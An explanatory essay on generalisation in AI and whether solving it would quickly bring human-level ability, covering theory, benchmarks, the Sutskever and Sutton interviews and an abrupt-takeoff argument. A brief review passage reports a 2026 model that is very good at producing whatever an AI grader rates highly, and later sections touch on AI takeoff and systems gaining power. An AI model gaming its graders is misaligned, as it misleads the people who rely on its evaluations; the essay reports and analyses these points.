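# Generalisation as the bottleneck in AI, and whether solving it would quickly bring human-level ability

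## What does it mean for an AI system to generalise?

In machine learning, generalisation is a system's ability to do well on cases that were absent from the data it learned from. A spam filter generalises when it catches a message nobody has sent before. A language model generalises when it answers a question that appears nowhere in its training text. Any useful learner does this to some degree, since a program that could only repeat its examples would be a lookup table. Researchers disagree about how well today's systems generalise. Some think generalisation is the main thing AI still lacks, and that a design which supplied it would soon bring human-level ability, meaning performance equal to that of competent people across most intellectual work. Others think larger models and broader training are already producing it gradually, and some doubt that it is a single ability. They disagree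 partly because the word covers very different achievements, from recognising one more photograph of a cat to taking up an unfamiliar profession.

### Training error and test error

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the function on examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch. The training error is the share of those examples that the finished model still gets wrong. A useless model can have a training error of zero, because a function with enough weights can store the answers. Engineers therefore hold some examples back from training and measure the test error on those. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two errors. A model with a wide gap has overfitted its training examples. A model that does badly even on its training examples has underfitted, but its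 gap may be tiny, so a small gap doesn't mean that a model is good.

The held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples. Someone collects ten thousand labelled photographs, shuffles them and sets a fifth aside. Both parts then follow the training distribution, which is the range of situations the training examples come from and how often each occurs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, note that the standard guarantee that a model's training error is close to its true error assumes a single fixed distribution. Their example is a spam filter that engineers train on one group's email and then give to a new user, whose mail has a different mix of senders and subjects. Cases that differ in kind from the training examples are out-of-distribution, and the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The filter may still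 work on such cases, but its test score isn't evidence either way.

### The water birds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a set of images that makes the problem easy to see. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier had to tell water birds, such as gulls and pelicans, from land birds. In the training images, 95% of each kind of bird appeared on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a water bird on land.

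The team trained a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly, including those 56. Its average accuracy on test images was 97.3%, but on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background it was 60.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The average hides this because it weights each combination by its share of the training images. Water birds on land make up about 1.2% of those, so a classifier that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points. An ordinary shuffled test set would hide the failure in the same way. Other training methods gave these results:

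| Training method | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained to a perfect fit | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group-robust, trained to a perfect fit | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group-robust, with a strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| The same, with an allowance for small groups | 93.7% | 90.5% |

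The classifier in the second row had 93.8% average accuracy but was wrong more than nine times in ten on its worst group. A rule that ignored the bird and went by the background would do about as badly. Longer training raised accuracy on that group to 60%, probably in part because the network memorised the exceptions.

"Group-robust" training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on whichever group currently has the highest error, instead of the average error. A network that fits every training image perfectly has no worst group left to improve, so the method also needs something that prevents a perfect fit, such as a penalty on large weights. Someone must also label the groups, which requires having spotted the misleading background beforehand. Some later methods need less labelling. One of them, JTT, needs group labels on the images used for tuning but not on the training images. *Group-robust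 Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists JTT's worst-group accuracy as 86.7%.

The repairs can also be narrow. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species inside the rare group and retested a range of corrected classifiers. Most of them lost accuracy. One that had scored slightly above the paper's own method on the original images fell by about 34.7%. All of these are small image classifiers, so their numbers don't show what a language model of 2026 can do. But for language models too, any accuracy figure applies to the particular mix of cases it was measured on.

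### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David and colleagues put the matter into a formula. Call the old conditions the source, S, and the new ones the target, T. Let h be the rule that the model has learned, εₛ(h) its error on the source and εₜ(h) its error on the target. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, they proved that

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A model's error on new data is at most its error on old data, plus a measure of how much the two sets of data differ, plus a term that is larger when no single rule fits both well.

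The distance d measures only the differences between the two sets of data that matter to the kind of rule the model can learn. Any two such rules disagree at some rate on the source and at some rate on the target, and ½ d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single such rule can achieve. If λ is large, no rule suits both settings, and training on the source cannot be expected to help.

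The proof is short. Let h* be that best joint rule.

- The target error of h is at most the target error of h*, plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
- That rate of disagreement is at most their disagreement on the source plus ½ d, by the definition of d.
- Their disagreement on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Add these up, and the two errors of h* make λ.

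To apply the formula to the water birds, suppose one available rule classifies images by the bird and is always right, and another classifies them by the background. The two rules disagree on 5% of the training images, but on 50% of a test set with every kind of bird spread evenly over both backgrounds. So ½ d is at least 0.45. λ is zero because the bird rule fits both sets. A model that has learned the background rule has a source error of 0.05, so the bound on its target error is at least 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50. Its actual target error would be 0.50, which could not be predicted from the source error alone.

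The bound only limits how large the error can be, and for very flexible models it is often uninformative. If the available rules can distinguish source from target perfectly, ½ d reaches 1, which an error rate can't exceed anyway. The bound still helps clarify what people disagree about. Those who want broader training data are trying to reduce d by making fewer situations count as new. Those who want a better learner hope for a method that arrives at the bird rule even when d is large, and the bound doesn't show whether one exists. Ben-David and colleagues also show that a little labelled data from the target helps. Giving this data more weight in training makes the distance between the two settings matter less, though a small sample adds noise.

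### Why every learner needs assumptions

A method with no built-in assumptions cannot generalise well from every kind of data. An old argument in philosophy and a newer one in mathematics both show this.

The philosophical argument is Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. *Goodman's new riddle of induction* presents it with 1,000 emeralds. All of them are green, so it seems reasonable to conclude that all emeralds are green. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before now. Every one of the 1,000 emeralds is also grue, so by the same reasoning all emeralds are grue, and the next one found will be blue. The observations support both conclusions equally. The mention of a time in its definition is not a good reason to reject "grue", because in a language that had "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" as basic words, the definition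 of "green" would have to mention a time instead.

The mathematical argument is known as the No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An algorithm makes three yes-or-no predictions, so there are eight possible sequences of right answers. Any algorithm will make no errors on one of these sequences, one error on three of them, two errors on another three, and three errors on the last. If the eight sequences are equally likely, its expected error rate is one half, the same as guessing.

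*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. However, 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the three observations, and equal numbers of them return each of the 19 possible answers for 0. One function that, like grue, fits the observations but gives an unexpected prediction is the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, which returns 9 for 0.

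The usual advice in statistics is to search only a small family of functions, because a small family can't fit everything and so is less prone to overfitting. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this advice doesn't identify which small family contains the true function. Here, the straight lines form a family of 361 functions, but so do the cubics that begin x³ − 4x², which include the odd function.

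Experience alone cannot supply the missing assumption either, because learning from past problems which assumptions tend to work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature computes one fixed function and dies if it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation contains every possible function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

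These theorems average over all possible worlds as though they were equally likely, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) stresses that their results depend on this. Nearly all of those worlds are patternless noise, whereas the world people live in has a good deal of pattern, so the theorems don't show that general learning is impossible, although people sometimes read them that way. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) treats generalisation as depending on how well a learning algorithm matches the actual world. The theorems leave open whether a single inductive bias, meaning an algorithm's built-in leanings, might serve for practically everything people care about. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argued that a preference for simplicity does.

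### Universal induction as a yardstick

Ray Solomonoff proposed an exact form of this preference in 1964. His method predicts with a weighted mixture of every possible computer program, treating each as a candidate explanation of the data. A program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of its length, and weight then shifts towards the programs that predict well. The mixture's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, exceeds that of any single program by at most about that program's length. If a 100-bit rule predicts a sequence perfectly, the mixture loses at most about 100 bits by not knowing the rule at the start, whether the sequence has a thousand entries or a billion.

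One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, just as the strangeness of "grue" depends on the vocabulary, so a contrived language could make any rule short. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the ideal learner all the information its user already has, which they call an information vantage point, and counting a rule as simple if a short program can produce it from that information. In their example, the text of *Hamlet* is long to write out, but a short command can retrieve it over an internet connection. Their main theorem is that, apart from a fixed constant, a rival can beat this ideal learner on some data only to the extent that the rival's code contains information about those data that the vantage point lacks.

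This lets us compare a model with the best inference the data allow. A model has generalised poorly if it fails on a new case where the ideal learner would have succeeded with the same information. If the information was missing, as when a model doesn't know last week's news, the failure is not one of generalisation. The water bird classifier probably did generalise poorly, since its training set contained 56 pictures of water birds on land, as well as pictures of land birds on water, and all of them were evidence against the background rule.

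The yardstick is a poor practical tool. No computer can run it, because that would require working out which programs ever finish. It also ignores computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computation perhaps even Plato could have found the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They cite several philosophers and computer scientists who reject Solomonoff's scheme as a standard for induction. The scheme guarantees only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than the ideal learner, which may still predict badly. Ebtekar and colleagues point to early signs that real networks lean towards simple functions in something like this way, including a network that other researchers trained on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff's method. This evidence is preliminary, as they acknowledge, and experiments are needed to show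 how close any actual system comes to the ideal.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to judging AI systems by their skill at set tasks, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A system can reach almost any level at chess this way and still be helpless at everything else. A strong human player must have used some general ability to learn chess, since nobody is born knowing it, but a program can become strong without that ability.

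He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, roughly:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure averages this over a range of tasks, weighting each by how much it matters. Prior knowledge is the share of a solution already present in the system at the start. Experience includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system, so repetition does not add to it. Generalisation difficulty is high when the shortest program that handles the training situations needs a lot of rewriting to handle the later ones.

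Chollet gives a small example with two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits them is "true above zero", which fails if the next point is −0.1 and true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right. Chollet acknowledges that this is in some tension with the preference for short programs. Solomonoff's method largely avoids the problem by keeping the longer programs in the mixture instead of relying only on the shortest.

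The formula depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which no general procedure can compute, so it is a guide for designing tests rather than a score to calculate. Chollet's attempt at such a test became the ARC-AGI series of puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient skill acquisition is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of this broad concept reduces to it. Chollet had not claimed that it does, and offered his definition as a useful one among many.

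He also distinguished degrees of generalisation:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position never meets anything uncertain.
- **Local.** The system handles new examples of a known kind, given plenty of training examples. A classifier that sorts unseen photographs of cats and dogs does this.
- **Broad.** The system copes with a whole field of activity, including situations its makers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
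- **Extreme.** The system takes on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything before. In 2019 humans, and possibly some other animals, were his only examples.

In 2019, Chollet judged that even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* later said that the current type of neural network is confined to local generalisation, and that a language model cannot handle anything with no direct equivalent in its training data. That passage predates the ARC-AGI results of 2026 and may be out of date.

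At any of these degrees, a situation may be new only to the system, or also to the people who built it. If developers study the style of a test and train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, the model may solve puzzles it has never encountered. This is generalisation of a kind, but some of the credit belongs to the developers, who knew what kind of puzzle to prepare it for.

### Where today's models do their learning

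Current language models acquire their abilities in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text and other data, which largely determines its weights. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the actions that lead to high scores become more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still learn a task from material in the current session, such as a few worked examples or the manual for an unfamiliar tool. Researchers call this in-context learning.

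The term "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous for a system trained in stages, because each stage has its own distribution. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, describe a coding request in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered the code thoroughly while fine-tuning never covered the format, so a failure there is a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. Companies often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a case was new. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), psychologists who compare generalisation in people and machines, argue that training corpora have grown so large that it is hard to separate generalisation from experience.

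Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It also has two senses, depending on whether the learner is the training procedure or the trained model. In training, it concerns how much text and how many trial runs it takes to form the weights, starting from a network with almost no abilities. Within a session, it concerns how many examples or attempts the trained model needs before it can do something new, starting with everything that training put into its weights.

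A system can learn very inefficiently in training and very quickly within a session, and the inefficient training may even be what makes the quick learning possible. In Chollet's fraction, a model that masters a new game from one page of rules counts as having little experience but an enormous amount of prior knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues likewise allow a pretrained model's vantage point to include its training data. Two writers may therefore both be right when one calls language models hopelessly inefficient learners, meaning in training, and the other calls them remarkably fast ones, meaning within a session.

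They may also disagree about what happens within the session. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes in-context learning as retrieving small programs memorised in training. Ebtekar and colleagues cite work that likens it to Bayesian inference, in which belief shifts gradually among hypotheses as evidence comes in. The two descriptions are similar, since using a few examples to choose among stored programs is much like choosing among hypotheses. The main disagreement is over whether a model can put together a program that it did not memorise.

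Skills that a model gains within a session also tend to be lost when the session ends, unless the harness (the software around the model) saves notes for the next one. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from experience after release and retains what it learns, would require a system to learn as quickly as models do within a session and as lastingly as they do in training.

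## What is the argument that solving generalisation would soon bring human-level AI?

People who expect human-level AI soon after generalisation is solved believe that everything else it needs already exists. They usually make only parts of this argument. The best-known parts come from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interviews with the researchers Ilya Sutskever and Richard Sutton in late 2025. A post on the forum LessWrong adds a reason to expect a sudden change.

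### Sutskever's diagnosis

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, when he left and started a research company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI). His interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), began with the puzzle that models were doing very well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged far behind. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug. The model agrees that it made a mistake and fixes it, but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model agrees again and brings back the first bug, and it can keep alternating between the two.

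Sutskever offered two explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, was that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. The second concerned how developers choose training tasks. They pretrain models on all the data they can get, but for reinforcement learning someone has to build the practice tasks. Sutskever suspected that developers take their ideas for these, perhaps without meaning to, from the tests they want the next model to do well on. Skills learned for a test could still be useful elsewhere, so this explains the gap only if models also generalise poorly and get better at the tests but little else.

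Patel saw two possible remedies: developers could keep adding more varied training tasks, or they could look for a method that gets more general skill out of each task. Sutskever replied by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate variations.

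When Patel asked what the second student had before those 100 hours, Sutskever called it the "it" factor and said only that he had once studied with someone like that. The comparison also leaves out what else the second student had learned by then. In Chollet's terms, a student with a lot of prior knowledge could do well after 100 hours without being an unusually efficient learner. Patel similarly asked whether childhood might be the human equivalent of pretraining. Sutskever granted some similarity, but said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, yet somehow knows those things more deeply.

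Overall, he judged that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he considered this more fundamental than any other shortcoming they discussed. One of the others was the lack of good value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going, so that a learner needn't wait for the final result. Sutskever expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but he thought developers could get the same results without them, only more slowly. Better generalisation would have to come from something else, and he said he had ideas about what that was but couldn't discuss them publicly.

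### His forecast, and what happened next

Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on larger models and more data to improve results. He believed another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and the resulting systems to still lack the important thing, which nobody yet knew how to build. Asked when a system would learn as well as a person and become superhuman as a result, he said 5 to 20 years, or about 2030 to 2045.

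Within days he qualified the prediction. An update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports his clarification on X that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. This is much harder to test than his original remark. Progress did not peter out in 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December that progress had sped up sharply during the year and that he expected it to speed up again in 2027. According to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026), he recalled that few people in January had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics.

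Sutskever's original account gave no date for a stall, but one within a year would have been early even by that account. He had also told Patel that companies might earn enormous revenue while their methods were stalling, so commercial success wouldn't count against his view either. Strong evidence against it would be systems built by today's methods starting to learn new jobs as quickly and reliably as people do.

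### Sutton's objection to current training methods

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, made a more sweeping claim than Sutskever's in an interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025). Nearly all modern networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. Sutton objected that this only finds a solution to the problems the network has seen. If several solutions fit those problems but only some work on new ones, he argued, "there's nothing in the algorithms" that favours the ones that do.

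The water bird classifier is a small example of this, since a rule based on the background, plus a memorised list of exceptions, fits the training images as well as a rule based on the bird. Sutton's own example was catastrophic interference, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned before. He counted this as bad generalisation, because training on one thing worsens behaviour on another. He credited good generalisation to researchers, who try one design after another until something works.

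Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems, which looks like generalisation over an ever wider range. Sutton replied that nobody knows what such a model had already seen in training, and that if only one method solves all the problems of some kind, a system that finds it hasn't had to choose well among alternatives. Patel then said that many different programs can meet the same specification, and that models were increasingly writing the ones experienced developers prefer. Sutton again attributed this to people adjusting the systems until they behaved well.

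Taken literally, his claim that nothing in the algorithms favours good solutions is probably too strong. Ebtekar and colleagues point to early signs that networks lean towards simple functions, which would favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. A weaker claim, that gradient descent doesn't guarantee good generalisation, is easy to accept, but less follows from it. If researchers can usually use trial and error to find a design that generalises, the lack of an automatic method makes progress slower and more laborious but doesn't stop it.

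Sutton thought language models were the wrong starting point, because they learn to imitate what people write and have no goal that would let them check whether they were right. He proposed instead an agent that learns throughout its life from the consequences of its own actions. Sutskever also thought continual learning was important, but he said much less about how to build a system that does it.

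### Why one discovery might be enough

Neither interview explains why better generalisation should arrive suddenly. *Why I think abrupt AI takeoff*, the LessWrong post, offers a reason. "Takeoff" is the forum's word for a rapid rise of AI to world-changing power. The writer describes the post as quickly written and invites corrections, but it sets out its reasoning in numbered steps, which makes it easy to examine. Rearranged so that each step follows from earlier ones, it goes like this:

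1. Within any one field, progress comes in lumps, because a powerful new abstraction can bring large gains at once.
2. The parts of a cognitive architecture, meaning the overall design of a mind, are useful in every field.
3. Designing cognitive architectures is itself a field, so it also progresses in lumps.
4. A new part of this kind would therefore bring rapid progress in many fields together, so the ability to generalise grows in lumps.
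5. Takeoff happens once machines can generalise well enough to pass some threshold.
6. There is therefore a high chance that some small further effort will carry them past it.

As evidence for lumps within a single field, the writer mentions people's "aha" moments, "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero, but admits to being unable to say exactly why AlphaGo Zero is relevant. For the other steps, the writer relies mainly on the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human minds form useful abstractions in almost any field, and humans, unlike chimpanzees, took over the world. Commenters on the post dispute both the grokking example and this reading of human evolution.

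Even if all that evidence holds, the last step requires a further assumption about how much each discovery adds. Suppose machines are 40 points short of the threshold on some scale. A typical discovery worth 50 points would take them past it, but if discoveries are typically worth 2 points, machines will need about twenty of them, and progress will look smooth from a distance. The post gives no reason to think that typical discoveries are large compared with the remaining gap.

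An abrupt change also needn't come soon. The writer acknowledges that if progress is lumpy, a lot of work may sometimes produce almost nothing. If a single discovery would be enough, and discoveries of this size came at random about once every twenty years on average, the chance of one within five years would be about 22%, and within twenty years about 63%. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true rate.

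### The case in four premises

Put together, the interviews and the post suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Weak generalisation is what now holds AI systems back.
2. Good generalisation rests on a mechanism shared across fields.
3. Current methods will not supply that mechanism, so someone must find a new design.
4. Computing power, data and engineering are already in place, so human-level ability would follow soon after the discovery.

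None of these sources states all four premises, and Sutskever and Sutton would probably each reword some of them. But the conclusion requires all of them, and how it fails depends on which one is false.

Sutskever cites the returning bug and the gap between test scores and economic effect as evidence that generalisation is the bottleneck, but both have other possible explanations. A model might do badly in an office because it can't access the company's records, because it doesn't retain information from the day before, or because it makes a mistake once every fifty steps in a long task. Better generalisation would help with only some of these problems. If several obstacles matter about equally, solving generalisation would improve the system, but the other obstacles would still limit it.

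The puzzle continued into 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), a review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also found it very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which fits Sutskever's suspicion about training tasks. But he added that people had thought such trouble was over. If earlier models had largely got past it using the same general methods, then at least part of the trouble comes from how a company trains a particular model, which the company can change without a new theory of learning.

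Sutskever used evolution to argue for a shared mechanism. People may see and move well because hundreds of millions of years of evolution built the necessary knowledge into their brains. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for that, yet people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concluded that people must have a better general way of learning. SSI's research apparently pursues this idea. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian-language news report from July 2026, quotes him as saying that the research centres on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has also pointed to the brain to argue that such a mechanism exists.

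The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Mathematics and programming may draw on much older abilities, such as planning, spatial sense and keeping track of what other people mean, which had a long time to evolve. If people's skill in new fields comes from combining many old abilities, there may be no single mechanism to copy. A discovery that made machines better at mathematics would then bring little improvement elsewhere, and machines would reach human level in one field after another over a long period.

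Sutton went further than Sutskever and said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, since language is a thin layer on top. He was replying to Patel, who had pointed out that no animal can make semiconductors and argued that researchers need to understand what makes humans special. This is a problem for the argument as a whole, because if squirrels already have most of the general mechanism, then having it is clearly not enough for intellectual work. A supporter could reply that language models already have the thin layer and lack only what the squirrel has. That may be right, but human-level ability would then depend on combining the two, and Sutton thought that starting from language models was a mistake.

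Leading researchers disagree about whether current methods will supply the mechanism. A January 2026 post on John D. Cook's blog, "AGI, ASI, A*I", collects some of their remarks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that the rate of improvement suggested AI would reach human level by 2026 or 2027. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that it was hard to know what was needed. The post also recalls that some people felt something was missing around the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Reasoning models and tool use have arrived since, so it would have been wrong to say then that nothing more was needed.

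That history can support either side, depending on what counts as a new design. Reasoning models still use transformers and gradient descent, but they depend on a kind of training that GPT-4 didn't have. If every useful change counts as new, the premise is almost certainly true but uninformative, because companies make such changes all the time. Sutskever conceded to Patel that the line between scaling a method and finding a better use for the same computers gets blurred. His argument needs the stronger claim that the missing mechanism lies outside the improvements companies are already making.

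If that is false, human-level ability may still come, and may come sooner, but it would come through many improvements, no single one of which would solve generalisation. Patel expects something close to this. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he expects language models to reach artificial general intelligence first and then build successors along the lines Sutton describes.

### Are the computers, data and engineering ready?

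The word "soon" in the conclusion depends most on the last premise. In support of it, Sutskever argued that researchers have needed surprisingly little computing power to show that important ideas work. He and his colleagues trained AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current boom in neural networks, on two graphics processors. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 processors of the time, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. If that pattern holds, a company with a few billion dollars can afford to test a new learning principle.

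But proving an idea in a small experiment costs much less than building a human-level system with it. Patel pointed out that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it at increasingly large scales. Sutskever agreed, and added that the task would be harder if a human neuron does more computation than researchers assume, as it may. In that case, humans would still show that such learning is possible, but not that present computers can manage it at a reasonable cost.

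SSI's progress since then shows how far an idea can be from a finished system. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in SSI and would give it access to enough new hardware to increase its computing power about tenfold. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) quoted Sutskever as saying that SSI now had research worth scaling up, but noted that the company had not yet released any notable models or papers. In late August Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a release might be near, but none appears to have followed by early December.

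The deal is good evidence that a laboratory with a promising idea can get large computers quickly, which supports the premise, but it is weak evidence that the idea works, since outsiders can't examine it. Many investors are making similar bets. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories that had raised a total of $23 billion, including about $8 billion for SSI. Fewer than 35% of the laboratories had released a commercial product.

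A system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less data, so the supply of text would hardly matter. But it would still need the right experience, and people learn much of what they know about a job only by doing it. If that experience is slow to collect, or if the new design needs several more years of engineering, human-level performance could remain some way off even after generalisation is solved.

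### Learning like a person, performing like a person, and exceeding everyone

People who discuss this argument often treat three different conclusions as one. A machine might learn as much as a person from the same experience. It might perform as well as competent people across most intellectual work, which is what human-level ability means here. Or it might exceed all people at nearly everything. A bright 15-year-old meets the first standard but falls far short of the second. A system could also meet the second without the first, if its makers trained it at enormous expense on every kind of work.

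Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years is mainly about learning, although Patel's question also included the step to superhuman ability. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder* quotes his prediction, from a speech at the University of Toronto, that AI will one day be able to do everything people can. His use of "superintelligence" can be confusing, because he agreed with Patel that it could mean a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how. He pictures such a mind learning its skills on the job. He also expects some future systems to be extremely powerful, especially if they run on very large computer clusters.

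Sutton accepts all three conclusions but gave Patel no dates. He said that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will tend to gain resources and power. The LessWrong post goes directly to the last conclusion. It models its threshold on humans overtaking other animals and has no separate stage at which machines only match people. Patel reverses the usual order and expects language models to reach human-level performance before there are machines that learn like people.

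Sutskever thought it was hard to predict how quickly a good learner would change the world. He considered very rapid economic growth possible, because there would be strong pressure to put many fast-learning workers to use. But he also noted that the world is large, that its parts move at different speeds, and that countries would probably adopt different rules. He doubted that running many copies of one excellent researcher would help as much as people suppose, because research gains more from people who think differently from one another.

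## Why might general learning ability matter more than skill at particular tasks?

A company could train a separate AI system for each job and never build one that learns like a person. The argument that one discovery would soon bring human-level ability assumes that this approach would fail for some important jobs, or that a good general learner would overtake it. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gave reasons to believe this in his essay *AGI safety from first principles* (2020).

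### Training for each task, or generalising to it

Ngo called the first method the task-based approach, in which developers optimise a system for each task they want it to do. He compared this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, but only after engineers have designed a device for each use. The programs that had mastered Go and StarCraft by 2020 were built this way. Each had played its game an enormous number of times and could do little else.

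In the generalisation-based approach, a system reuses skills it gained elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo's example was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that had learned only to predict the next word of a text and then did well on a range of other language tests. He saw the two approaches as ends of a scale, since where one task stops and the next begins is partly a matter of choice. For example, if a chess program trains against itself and then plays people, whose style is different, you could call that one task or two.

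His first reason for expecting generalisation to matter was human history. Evolution gave people the ability to learn quickly, sense, move and deal with one another, and childhood adds language and knowledge of society. Hardly any of this is practice for adult jobs. People do those jobs by reusing older skills, above all abstraction, which lets them find the structure that different situations share.

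Sutskever used similar facts to argue for a single better way of learning. Ngo needed only the weaker claim that a learner trained on one set of tasks can become good at a very different set. The human case supports that claim, though it may exaggerate how far evolved abilities generalise, because people designed modern jobs around what people can already do.

Ngo's second reason was that some jobs offer too few examples. A chief executive sets strategy, hires senior staff and gives speeches, and the right choices depend on the industry, the company's culture, its rivals, governments and how all of these will change over decades. A simulation that captured this would have to include a large part of the world. Real chief executives can't supply enough data either, because reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps even for much simpler tasks.

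He expected the task-based approach to go a long way where data is plentiful. He was confident it would produce superhuman self-driving cars first, and he thought it might automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics if developers could gather the right data. He didn't rule out training a system directly for a chief executive's job, given an enormous effort. But he thought systems trained on other, data-rich tasks would learn to plan and adapt, and could do that job sooner.

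### Drexler's specialised services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, defended the task-based route, and Ngo was sceptical of it. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that many specialised AI services could together do everything people want from a general intelligence. He pictured tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together, and each service as a tile that covers some region. A request would then go through up to three stages:

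1. The system looks for a service whose tile covers the task and passes the task to it.
2. If the task falls in a gap between tiles, a system that specialises in training new models builds a service to fill the gap.
3. If that fails too, AI research systems search through new designs, training methods and data until something works.

Each stage covers more ground than the one before, but is slower and more expensive.

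Drexler had good reasons for preferring this. Engineers can test a stable component separately and reuse it, and competing services can check each other's work. Learning can also happen centrally, using the pooled experience of many copies. Unlike a person, the system that does the work can then download a skill without learning anything itself.

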